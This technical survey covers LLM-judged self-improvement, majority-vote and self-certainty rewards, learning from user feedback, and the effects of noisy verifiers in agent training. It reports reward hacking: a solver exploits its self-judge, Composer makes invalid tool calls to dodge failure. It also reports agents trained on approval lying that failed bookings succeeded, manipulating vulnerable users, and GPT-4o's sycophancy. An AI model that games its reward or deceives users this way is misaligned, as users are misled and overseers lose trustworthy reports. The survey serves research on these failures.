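Another way to steady a judge is to ask it narrower questions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, do this in MADE, an evolutionary search in which an LLM judge takes the place of the scoring program that AlphaEvolve needs. One model first turns the request into a list of yes-or-no requirements. For a chart, "is this a good chart?" becomes "is it a scatter plot?", "does it have a title?" and so on. A candidate's score is

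requirements met / requirements listed.

In each round, the judge marks every requirement and explains what is missing. A creator model then uses the judge's comments to revise the better half of the candidates. The best candidates also pass unchanged into the next round. The experiments used only four candidates and three rounds.

On DevAI, a set of software development tasks, MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best of three existing development agents. On the hard part of InfoBench, which tests whether a model can follow many instructions at once, the share of answers that satisfied every constraint rose from 72% to 95%.

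These gains are large, but they don't come from self-comparison, because the creator was a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and the judge was the stronger GPT-4o. Some of the improvement probably came from knowledge the judge passed on in its comments. The judge also supplied the reported scores on two further benchmarks, a chart-drawing test and a general reasoning test.

The list of requirements is also fixed before the search begins, so an item that the first model left off, such as who works on Sundays at the café, doesn't count. Comparing two rotas directly might reveal the missing item, so the two approaches are worth combining.

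### Training on the model's own verdicts

The methods so far do not change the model's weights. Developers can also use a model's own judgement as the reward in training, where the loop runs for many more steps.

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, with a method called RLSR. They began with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. Checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic, which is easier than searching for one. A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, wrote solutions, and a frozen copy of the same model judged each one correct or incorrect. These judgments provided the reward for training with GRPO. The judge received only the final answer, so that a persuasive explanation could not influence its verdict.

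The outcome depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With the most explicit of the four versions tested, training matched a run that used a real checker, and both gained about 20% over the untrained model. With the other three, the judge was accurate at first, but the solver gradually found wrong answers that the judge would accept. The judge's false-positive rate rose, and the reward drifted away from the true success rate.

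The researchers could see which versions had failed because a real checker was running in the background. Without one, a developer would have seen only the judge's verdicts. The experiment shows that a good self-judging prompt can exist, even for a small model, but it gives no way to recognise one when the answers can't be checked.

On integration problems, the judge misgraded about 10% of correct answers and about 10% of incorrect ones, but the solver still improved. In a further experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems and scored 43% on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest. That was an 8% improvement on the original model. Simonds and colleagues stress that it also beat GPT-4o's 42%, but the exam has only 20 questions, so a one-point lead means very little. The score then levelled off. The researchers think this was probably because the judge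 stayed frozen while the solver improved.

A last experiment gives better evidence that judging can be easier than solving. GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the exam, served as the judge for a model that started at 50%. The trained model reached 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. A judge can evidently help train a model to solve problems that the judge can't solve, at least when the answers are easy to check. Integrals are easy to check because differentiating a correct answer gives back the original function.

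### Rewarding the most popular answer

A model can also produce a reward without judging anything. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question many times and the most common answer becomes the label. Attempts that match the label earn 1 and the rest earn 0. If five of eight attempts give 42 and three give 36, GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.77 to each 42 and −1.29 to each 36. If the correct answer is 36, training lowers the probability of the only correct attempts.

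Whether voting helps depends on how often a single attempt is right. For a question with two possible answers, the arithmetic is simple:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

More votes make the label better in the first row and worse in the second. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general result. Let α be the share of questions on which the model's usual answer is wrong, and suppose that on every question the chance of a correct attempt is at least γ away from one half. With m attempts per question,

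share of wrong labels = α, give or take at most e^(−2mγ²).

The second term comes from sampling luck and shrinks quickly as m grows, but the first doesn't depend on m. The model generally can't estimate α from its own answers either, because 95% agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as 95% agreement on a right one. Agreement measures the model's consistency, and it is evidence of truth only to the extent that the model is already right more often than not.

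Wang and colleagues accept this limit and work on the other term. Their method makes smaller changes where the vote is close, and it matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 tests. It can't help when the model is confidently wrong.

Repeated training makes the problem worse because each round changes the model that produces the votes. Suppose 55% of attempts give the wrong answer, and each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by 1.5. After five rounds, 90% of attempts are wrong. After ten, 98.6% are wrong, and most groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer. GRPO then gets no training signal from those groups, so it can't recover the correct answer from them. The growth rate is invented, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round.

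That work breaks the cycle by using an outside tool to check answers before the vote, which can overturn a popular mistake. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead looks for the stage when correct answers lose their majority, by tracking how dominant the leading answer is on each question and how often it has recently changed. These measures can be used to identify unstable questions, but not to determine which of the competing answers is right.

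The vote also discards information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that voting treats every minority answer alike, whether one attempt gave it or nearly half did, and that on hard problems the correct answer is often in the minority.

### How these rewards compare with true ones

Self-certainty removes the vote as well. It rewards the model for confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared majority vote and self-certainty with true rewards by training Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on 1,024 problems.

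True rewards worked widely, and in a related experiment they improved every combination of model and subject, even with only eight training problems. Majority vote helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra mathematical training, which improved on mathematics and science. The other models failed, including Qwen2.5-3B, which improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

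The collapse is not a malfunction of the training method. A model that answers "7" to every question agrees with itself perfectly and can be completely confident, so it earns the highest possible reward under either scheme. Training that continues for long enough may find that solution. A true reward gives such a model almost nothing. (Loops can also decline over many rounds for other reasons.)

If anything, the experiment favored majority voting. Rahman and colleagues used the correct answers to keep only the training problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This removed the problems that the model always got wrong, which a developer without an answer key couldn't do.

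The researchers also found a way to help Llama-3.2-3B, which had gained nothing from majority voting. It improved with voting after they trained it first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. Training on the solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. They attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers, since models that learned poorly often reached correct answers through steps that didn't justify them. However, the worked solutions all had verified final answers, so this remedy uses ground truth before the voting loop starts.

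RHO's self-consistency step also relies on agreement, and it includes a request for instructions that make the agent's behaviour more consistent. But while majority-vote training rewards agreement directly for hundreds of steps, RHO uses disagreement once, as a sign of where something went wrong. The model then examines the attempts and what the environment returned to identify the problem. If an agent made the same mistake in all three attempts, disagreement wouldn't reveal it, but RHO wouldn't reward it either.

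Voting has a more basic limit for planning work. *Learning on the Job* (2025) notes that majority-vote training works only where answers have a fixed form, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, which ruled out programming tasks. Sixteen schedules for a large fleet will probably all differ, leaving no majority. On a problem as small as the consultant's day, attempts will match, but the vote can still be wrong. If ten of 16 attempts choose B, C and D, worth 65, and six choose A and B, worth 67, voting trains the agent towards the worse schedule, although adding up the values would have shown which was better.

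## What can user reactions and later outcomes teach an agent?

An agent that compares its own attempts can't learn a preference that none of them reflects. But the café manager sees at once that a rota gives somebody a third Sunday in a row, and changes it. Reactions like this contain information that no checker or judge inside the loop had. However, people react only to the rota they received, and often before they know how it will turn out.

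### What each signal measures

Suppose a repair firm has more requests than it can handle, and an agent decides which clients to offer appointments and when. The firm receives at least five signals about the agent's work.

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The client found the offer good enough | Minutes or hours after the offer | Whether another time would have suited better |
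| Edit | What a dispatcher changed in the schedule | When the dispatcher reviews it | Faults that the dispatcher overlooked |
| Cancellation | The appointment stopped suiting the client | Any time before the visit | Whether the offer was poor or the client's plans changed |
| Complaint | A fault bad enough to report | After the client notices it, perhaps weeks later | Clients who leave without complaining |
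| Missed deadline | Whether the work finished in time | When the deadline passes | Which of many earlier decisions caused the delay |

Early signals let developers update an agent often. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit and that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a live test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which users kept the model's edits in their code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, without error ranges. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a complete result.

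Outcomes that arrive late can make a new version look better than it is. A version that the firm installed yesterday will have fewer cancellations than last month's version because its clients have had less time to cancel. A fair comparison counts cancellations within the same number of days after each booking.

Most users give no explicit reaction. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can mark a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages receive one. They trained a model to predict these reactions and treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although most of those messages were probably fine.

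### The missing comparison

The firm learns how a client reacted to the appointment it offered, but not how the same client would have reacted to a different one. If it always offers mornings, it can't learn from its records whether clients prefer afternoons, no matter how many it collects.

The firm can fill this gap by sometimes choosing at random. Suppose that in each of 100 cases it offers a morning with probability 0.8 and an afternoon with probability 0.2. It happens to make 80 morning offers, of which clients accept 48, and 20 afternoon offers, of which they accept 15. An agent that learns from the number of acceptances will favour mornings, by 48 to 15, even though clients accepted 75% of the afternoon offers and only 60% of the morning ones.

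Inverse-propensity weighting turns such records into an estimate for a policy that the firm has not tried. Each result counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would have made that offer:

estimated acceptance = (1/n) × sum of rᵢ × (new policy's chance of making offer i) / (old policy's chance of making it),

where n is the number of cases and rᵢ is 1 if the client accepted and 0 otherwise. A policy of always offering afternoons would make each afternoon offer with certainty, so each afternoon acceptance counts 1/0.2 = 5 times and each morning acceptance counts zero times. The estimate is (15 / 0.2) / 100 = 75%. For a policy of always offering mornings, it is (48 / 0.8) / 100 = 60%.

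Here, dividing acceptances by offers gives the same answers as weighting. The weights matter when the chance of an offer differs between clients. If the firm offers afternoons to half of its retired clients and a tenth of the others, an afternoon acceptance counts twice for a retired client and ten times for anyone else. The firm must therefore record the chance of each offer at the time, and every offer the new policy would make must have had a chance above zero.

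The method fails if the firm did not randomise. Suppose a dispatcher offered afternoons only to the 20 clients who had said they liked them, and 15 accepted. If only 24 of the other 80 would have accepted an afternoon, offering afternoons to all 100 would give an acceptance rate of 39%. The formula would give 75%, because it treats those 20 clients as typical of all 100. More records of the same kind would not correct the error.

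Even with random offers, 20 afternoons is a small sample. The 75% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the 15-point lead over mornings could easily be luck. With the same split between mornings and afternoons, the firm would need about 220 cases for a 15-point lead to be twice its standard error. The estimate also assumes that one client's answer doesn't depend on what the others were offered, and that there are enough afternoons for everyone.

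Requests that the agent declines leave even less evidence, since they can't produce a cancellation or a missed deadline. If the firm scores only the jobs it accepts, the agent can improve its score by declining the hard ones. Cursor had a similar problem. Its training discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

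### What edits and complaints add

An edit supplies part of the missing comparison because it shows what the agent should have produced. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three kinds of feedback in a single edit. If the café manager swaps two shifts in the agent's rota, the new rota is an example to imitate, it is preferred to the agent's version, and the amount of editing is a penalty to reduce. A rota without edits is harder to interpret because the manager may have approved it or may not have had time to read it.

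Users can also explain in a complaint what the agent should change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts up to two signals from each reply. A judge model uses the reply to rate the agent's last action as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. "Thanks, looks good" gives a reward but no hint. Adding the hint to the prompt changes the probabilities that the agent's model assigns to each next word, and training moves the model without the hint towards those probabilities. With simulated users, the agent adapted to each user's preferences in about ten sessions.

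Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the content of a complaint helps a model fix an answer. They planted faults in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A strong model asked to improve the answers fixed 86% of the faults without feedback and 96% with it. A small model fixed 43% without feedback and 78% with it. With complaints from real conversations, the strong model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

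An LLM judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators well on the planted faults (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). The results on planted faults are therefore better evidence, although a model wrote the complaints about those faults.

The strong model fixed some planted faults only with the help of feedback. For these faults, a judge that compared the two revisions without reading the complaint preferred the corrected one just 55% of the time. A developer who uses such a judge to decide which lessons from users to keep may discard many of the useful ones.

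This may partly explain why earlier attempts to train on user feedback had disappointing results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of complaints improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not repeat Liu and colleagues' training, so other causes remain possible. Liu and colleagues also found that some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests, so training on praise alone could reward that behaviour.

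Some complaints apply only to the person who makes them. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. An agent could remember the rest only for the users who made them.

### Personal agents on AppWorld-P

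With real users, researchers rarely know exactly what each person wanted. Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, avoid this problem by inventing the users. Their benchmark, AppWorld-P, adds preferences to AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent can send messages, make payments and save songs. Each preference is an executable rule, a short program that determines when the preference applies and whether the agent's actions satisfied it. One rule requires text messages to end with the user's first name. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, stays fixed while its harness changes. The main measure is

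violation rate = rules broken / rules that applied, counted over all tasks.

The least informative feedback was a bare acceptance or rejection. In one test, a log listed the card used for each payment and whether the user accepted it, but never the card the user would have preferred. A harness that calculated each card's acceptance rate and gave the model the card with the highest rate had no violations after 20 payments. When the model had only a written instruction to use the habitual card, it chose wrongly 78% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among the four or five cards available.

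Another harness rejected wrong cards and gave the model up to three attempts, which reduced violations to 39%. Picking three different cards at random from five would miss the right one 40% of the time, so the rejections seem to have helped only by ruling cards out. A real user also would not want two wrong payments before the right one.

In a second experiment, the agent received complaints instead. It had to learn five preferences over 24 tasks, and the researchers tested it on other tasks along the way. They compared simplified versions of several published methods for updating a harness.

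| Method | What it keeps | Final violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 88% |
| Reflexion | The last three written reflections | Close to no memory |
| TRACE | Checks built from complaints, with up to three attempts per task | 57% |
| TEPA | One current rule for each topic | About 48% |
| ACE | Up to 12 separate notes | About 48% |
| Preferences stated in full | All five rules | 7% |

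ACE, TEPA and TRACE made most of their progress in the first six tasks and then stalled. The complaints may explain much of this, because for two of the five preferences they identified the faulty field but not the correct content. For example, the agent could learn that a payment note lacked a category tag, but not that the tag had to be "[personal]". If all five preferences applied equally often, an agent that learned the other three perfectly would still violate a preference in 40% of the cases where one applied.

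Complete corrections did not solve the problem either. Gan and colleagues tested a simpler method that rewrote the whole memory after each complaint, and it finished at 78% with complete corrections and 69% with ordinary complaints. How a harness stores a correction evidently matters, as well as what the correction contains.

Storing more statements didn't always help. In a separate test with eight preferences, violations fell from about 77% with no memory to 20% with ten stored statements, then rose to 25–27% with 20 or more. Every statement was about one of the eight preferences, and the longest memories contained repeats. All these results come from one model and invented users. The 24-task experiment tested each version on only six tasks, three times for each of three training runs.

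### Approval can arrive before the outcome

Approval is a proxy because users can approve of work that later fails them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. In one setting, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the agent reported the error, and when it lied, they rated the conversation before finding out. Training therefore taught the agent to claim that the booking had succeeded.

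With an LLM judge filtering harmful conversations out of the training data, the agent stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them. In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and give them that encouragement, while treating the rest appropriately.

Later evidence from real users shows milder effects. Meta trained a model to earn Love reactions, and Han and colleagues found that the most strongly trained version received 28% more of them in a live test. Its tone became more cheerful, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much of this training could also make the model repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

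The best-documented failure in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

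OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

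The live trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. OpenAI thought that several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show that the ratings alone caused the failure. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

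### Learning from later outcomes

A program can easily check that a booking exists before the agent receives any reward, but other outcomes are rare, late and hard to trace to one decision. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied whether users return to Ash, their company's mental health chatbot. They trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours over different periods, such as agreeing, gaining an insight, ending the session or coming back within some number of days.

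They then used these predictions to choose among possible replies in simulated conversations. Choosing the reply with the highest predicted chance of return improved predicted retention less than half as much as choosing by a weighted mix of 26 signals. One reply rarely changes the chance that somebody returns days later, so the predictions of return barely distinguished between candidates, while earlier behaviours gave the system more information for choosing between them.

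A user's early behaviour can be a poor substitute for the later outcome. Choosing replies only for the user's agreement achieved 95% of the mixed score's gain in predicted retention. Under policies that favoured such signals, users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. Choosing replies by the mixed score raised positive emotion and appreciation but did not significantly change distress.

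They report that a model trained on the mixed score also improved retention among real users. That is better evidence than the simulations, but retention is still a proxy for getting better. The researchers could not measure symptom changes at that scale. They rely on an association between use of Ash and improvement, which could arise partly because people who are improving keep using it.

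## How much judge error can the loop tolerate?

User reactions, LLM judges and self-written tests all sometimes give wrong feedback. How many errors an improvement loop can tolerate depends largely on whether they are random or systematic.

### Choosing between two agents

Suppose agent A does 60% of its tasks well and agent B does 65%. A judge passes 80% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, whichever agent wrote them. On average, the agents will score

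A: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 60%,

B: 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 62.5%.

B still leads, but by 2.5 points instead of five. The judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate is 0.5, so the measured gap between the agents is half the real one.

Detecting a smaller difference takes more test cases. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which here means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. That takes about 1,470 cases per agent with perfect grading. With this judge it takes about 5,960, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of cases. If a judge shrank the difference to a fifth, detecting it would take about 25 times as many cases as with perfect grading.

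Now suppose that A writes in a style the judge likes, so the judge passes 40% of A's bad outputs instead of 30%. A scores 64% and beats B. With 300 cases per agent, B would still score higher about a third of the time. With about 16,000 cases per agent, the developer has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for A, the worse agent. A small bias is enough to reverse the order here, because A wins if the judge passes more than 36.25% of A's bad outputs.

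Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, gives the general rule:

difference in scores = true difference + difference in the judge's average error.

A judge that overrates both agents equally therefore does no harm. A judge that favours the better agent is also harmless, at least when its scores are used only to choose between the two.

Mishler also tested how well automatic evaluators rank agents on five tasks where a program could compute the true result. Each task had 25 versions of an agent, with 50 runs per version. On the word game Wordle, the evaluator's scores for individual runs of the same version had a correlation of only 0.41 with the true results, but its average scores for the versions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true averages. It picked the better of two versions 87% of the time. On the other tasks, that figure ranged from 64%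 to 97%.

These figures probably overstate how well the evaluators work. The language model that wrote the evaluators had training data and instructions to match the true result as closely as possible. The versions differed in their underlying models as well as their prompts, so many of the gaps between them may have been larger than those between successive edits of one harness. The evaluator's averages and the true averages also came from the same 50 runs, so a lucky set of runs would raise both.

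Whether a judge that is right 64% of the time is good enough for a loop depends on the edits it judges. Suppose half of the proposed edits help, the other half do equal harm, and the loop keeps every edit the judge prefers. It keeps 64% of the helpful edits and 36% of the harmful ones, so the agent improves 28% as fast as it would with a perfect judge. If only a quarter of the edits help, the loop keeps 16 helpful edits and 27 harmful ones out of every 100 proposed, and the agent gets worse. A developer can avoid this by requiring a clear lead before keeping an edit, which again takes more test cases.

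### What errors do to training

In training, the judge's verdicts change the model that produces the next attempts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied whether errors in those verdicts only slow learning down or can make the model worse. They found that the answer depends on Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

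J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often, and negative for a judge that passes bad outputs more often. The judge in the two-agent example has J = 0.5.

Take a single task, and let p be the share of the model's attempts that are bad. An attempt earns 1 if the judge passes it and 0 otherwise. With TPR and FPR for the two rates, the average reward is

q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p = TPR − Jp,

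and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, GRPO's average advantages are therefore

good attempt: (TPR − q) / σ = Jp / σ,

bad attempt: (FPR − q) / σ = −J(1 − p) / σ.

The gap between them is J/σ. If J is positive, training makes good attempts more likely at the expense of bad ones.

To find how fast this happens, Rad and colleagues write p as 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where training adjusts the number z. A bad attempt occurs with probability p and moves z by its advantage times (1 − p). A good attempt occurs with probability 1 − p and moves z by its advantage times −p. Together they move z by −p(1 − p)J/σ on average. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

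dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)²,

where t is training time and η is the learning rate.

The outcome depends on the sign of J. When J is positive, bad attempts die out however poor the judge is, and the judge affects only how fast the model learns. When J is zero, nothing changes on average, and when J is negative, bad attempts take over.

The rate still matters because a project with a fixed budget may stop training well before the two models converge. If half of the model's attempts are bad, then according to the equation, reducing that share to 10% takes about 2.3 times as long with the example's judge as with a perfect one, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 times as long.

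J also leaves something out, because σ depends on how often the model succeeds. Compare a strict judge, which passes half of the good outputs and no bad ones, with a lenient judge, which passes every good output and half of the bad ones. Both have J = 0.5. On a hard task where 95% of attempts are bad, the gap J/σ is 3.2 with the strict judge and 1.0 with the lenient one. When 95% of attempts are good, the numbers swap. It therefore seems sensible to use a strict judge while the model mostly fails and a more lenient one once it mostly succeeds. (With only 16 attempts per task the strict judge's lead on hard tasks is smaller, because it often passes none of them.)

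Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs. They corrupted the rewards by different amounts and trained with GRPO for two passes over the data. On held-out problems, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, which is good evidence that the sign of J determines whether training helps or harms the model. The equation also predicts that a noisy judge eventually produces as good a model as a perfect one, but two passes are too few to establish this.

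### What the equation assumes

The equation describes one task, with good and bad attempts compared in a large group. It also requires the model to succeed occasionally, because p stays at 1 if every attempt is bad.

The most important assumption is that the judge's errors don't depend on what the model learns to produce. Suppose a judge passes 30% of bad letters to tenants because most bad letters contain an obvious fault. As training removes the obvious faults, the remaining bad letters are increasingly those with faults that the judge misses. Its false-positive rate might rise from 30% to 80%, which would bring J to zero although nobody had changed the judge. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can drift, in which case the equation gives only the current direction. (Training can also search out the judge's weak points, which is the subject of the next section.)

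The average J can also be high when the judge is worse than chance on some tasks. If J is 0.7 on 80% of tasks and −0.3 on the rest, the average is 0.5, the same as in the two-agent example. But the equation applies to each task separately, so training would improve the model on the first group and make it worse on the second, unless what it learned on the first group carried over.

### The dispute over noisy rewards

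Judging by their titles, two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about noisy rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. Their main experiment used Qwen3 8B, with 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote 16 programs. The researchers then decided at random, with a set probability, whether to reverse every test result for all 16, swapping passes and failures.

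The table shows the model's best score under correct tests, averaged over several training runs. The score is mostly the share of tests passed, with a penalty for answers in the wrong format.

| Chance of reversal | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. Choosing each run's best score favours checkpoints that did well by chance, so Plesner and colleagues also compared the models at two fixed points late in training. The loss was under one point for reversal rates up to 20%, and two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these losses. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

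The format penalty stayed correct throughout, so the model could still learn to put its program in a proper code block regardless of errors in the test results. This may explain the rise to 0.599 with J = 0.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys instead. They were responding to *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), which reported that a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were correct but in an unexpected format. A fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual review removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

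They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. The first model was 9.0% less accurate on the MATH-500 problem set and 8.5% to 10.0% less accurate on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. As the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 100%, the accuracy gap grew from 1.5% to 9.8%.

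Zhu and Kang's second experiment used real human mistakes. They sampled 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones.

Rahman and colleagues, whose work on majority voting appears above, also varied the share of training problems with corrupted answers from 0% to 90%. Their results fall between those of the two papers. Qwen models with strong mathematical training still improved on mathematics with noisy rewards. Once at least half of the answers were wrong, Llama did worse on mathematics and Qwen did worse on less familiar problems about graphs.

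### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Zhu and Kang, database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Random, redrawn each time | Fixed wrong answers from the model itself | Fixed human mistakes |
| Model | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five models, 32 to 685 billion parameters |
| Training tasks | 374 | 12,769 | 600 |
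| Passes over the tasks | About 33 | 3 | 10 |
| Loss against clean training | Under 1 point at up to 20% noise | 1.5% at 10% noise, 9.8% at 100% | 5.7% to 12.1% at 62% noise |

The type of error is probably the main explanation. In the Python experiment, each problem came up about 33 times. At a reversal rate of 20%, its rewards were reversed about seven times and correct about 26 times, so correct rewards outnumbered reversed ones on every problem. A wrong answer key gives the wrong signal all 33 times.

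Random reversals and wrong answer keys have different effects on Youden's index J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Reversing each verdict with 20% probability gives J = 0.6 on every problem. If 20% of the answer keys are wrong instead, J is 1 on the problems with correct keys and zero or negative on the rest. With a wrong key, the checker fails every correct attempt, so its true-positive rate is 0. If 40% of the model's incorrect attempts match the wrong key, J is −0.4. If none match, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

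The model being trained had produced Zhu and Kang's wrong answers itself, so its outputs were especially likely to match them. The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Training on the wrong answers rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make, as happens with a wrong majority vote.

The equation doesn't explain all of their results. When they replaced the answers with random whole numbers, accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model, even though the model could rarely match those answers and training might have been expected to do little. GRPO may have caused some of this drop by magnifying chance matches. If one of 16 attempts matches, its advantage is +3.87, however bad its reasoning.

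The two papers report similar results at low error rates. With 10% noise, the loss was about 0.6 points in the Python experiment and 1.5% in the mathematics experiment. At 50%, the loss was 30 points with random reversals on the Python problems, but only about 3% with wrong answer keys on MATH-500. This fits the account above, because random reversals at 50% make J zero on every problem, while wrong keys leave half of the problems with a perfect signal. The tasks and models differ too much to compare the exact sizes of the losses.

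Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that the model matters too. Models that generalised poorly reached their highest training reward much sooner than those that generalised well. In runs with eight correctly labelled mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to get close to its maximum and Llama-3.2-3B took 55. Llama's training reward rose almost the same way when the answers were corrupted, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers. A model can memorise an error only if the error stays the same over enough passes through the data.

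Training might tolerate less noise on other tasks than it did on the Python task. Many of the untrained model's answers failed to finish within the length limit, so part of the rise from 0.487 to 0.900 came from learning to finish and format an answer. Plesner and colleagues couldn't separate that gain from better programming. Clean training also levelled off near 0.9, which gave the noisier runs time to catch up. They also tried graduate-level science questions, where the model's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards and to 0.603 with 30% noise, but they ran each condition only once.

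The papers also use different standards. Plesner and colleagues emphasise that a model can improve despite errors, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how much better it would have been without them, and both can be true. Even the model trained entirely on wrong answers was slightly more accurate than the untrained one on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems when both were allowed several.

### Where an LLM judge falls

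An LLM judge that misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it every time. Such errors are closer to a wrong answer key than to random reversals, though an LLM judge's errors aren't exactly either. Zhu and Kang criticise the use of random reversals for this reason, pointing out that most checkers in practice are fixed rules. Plesner and colleagues likewise say their controlled experiments don't cover a checker with persistent blind spots.

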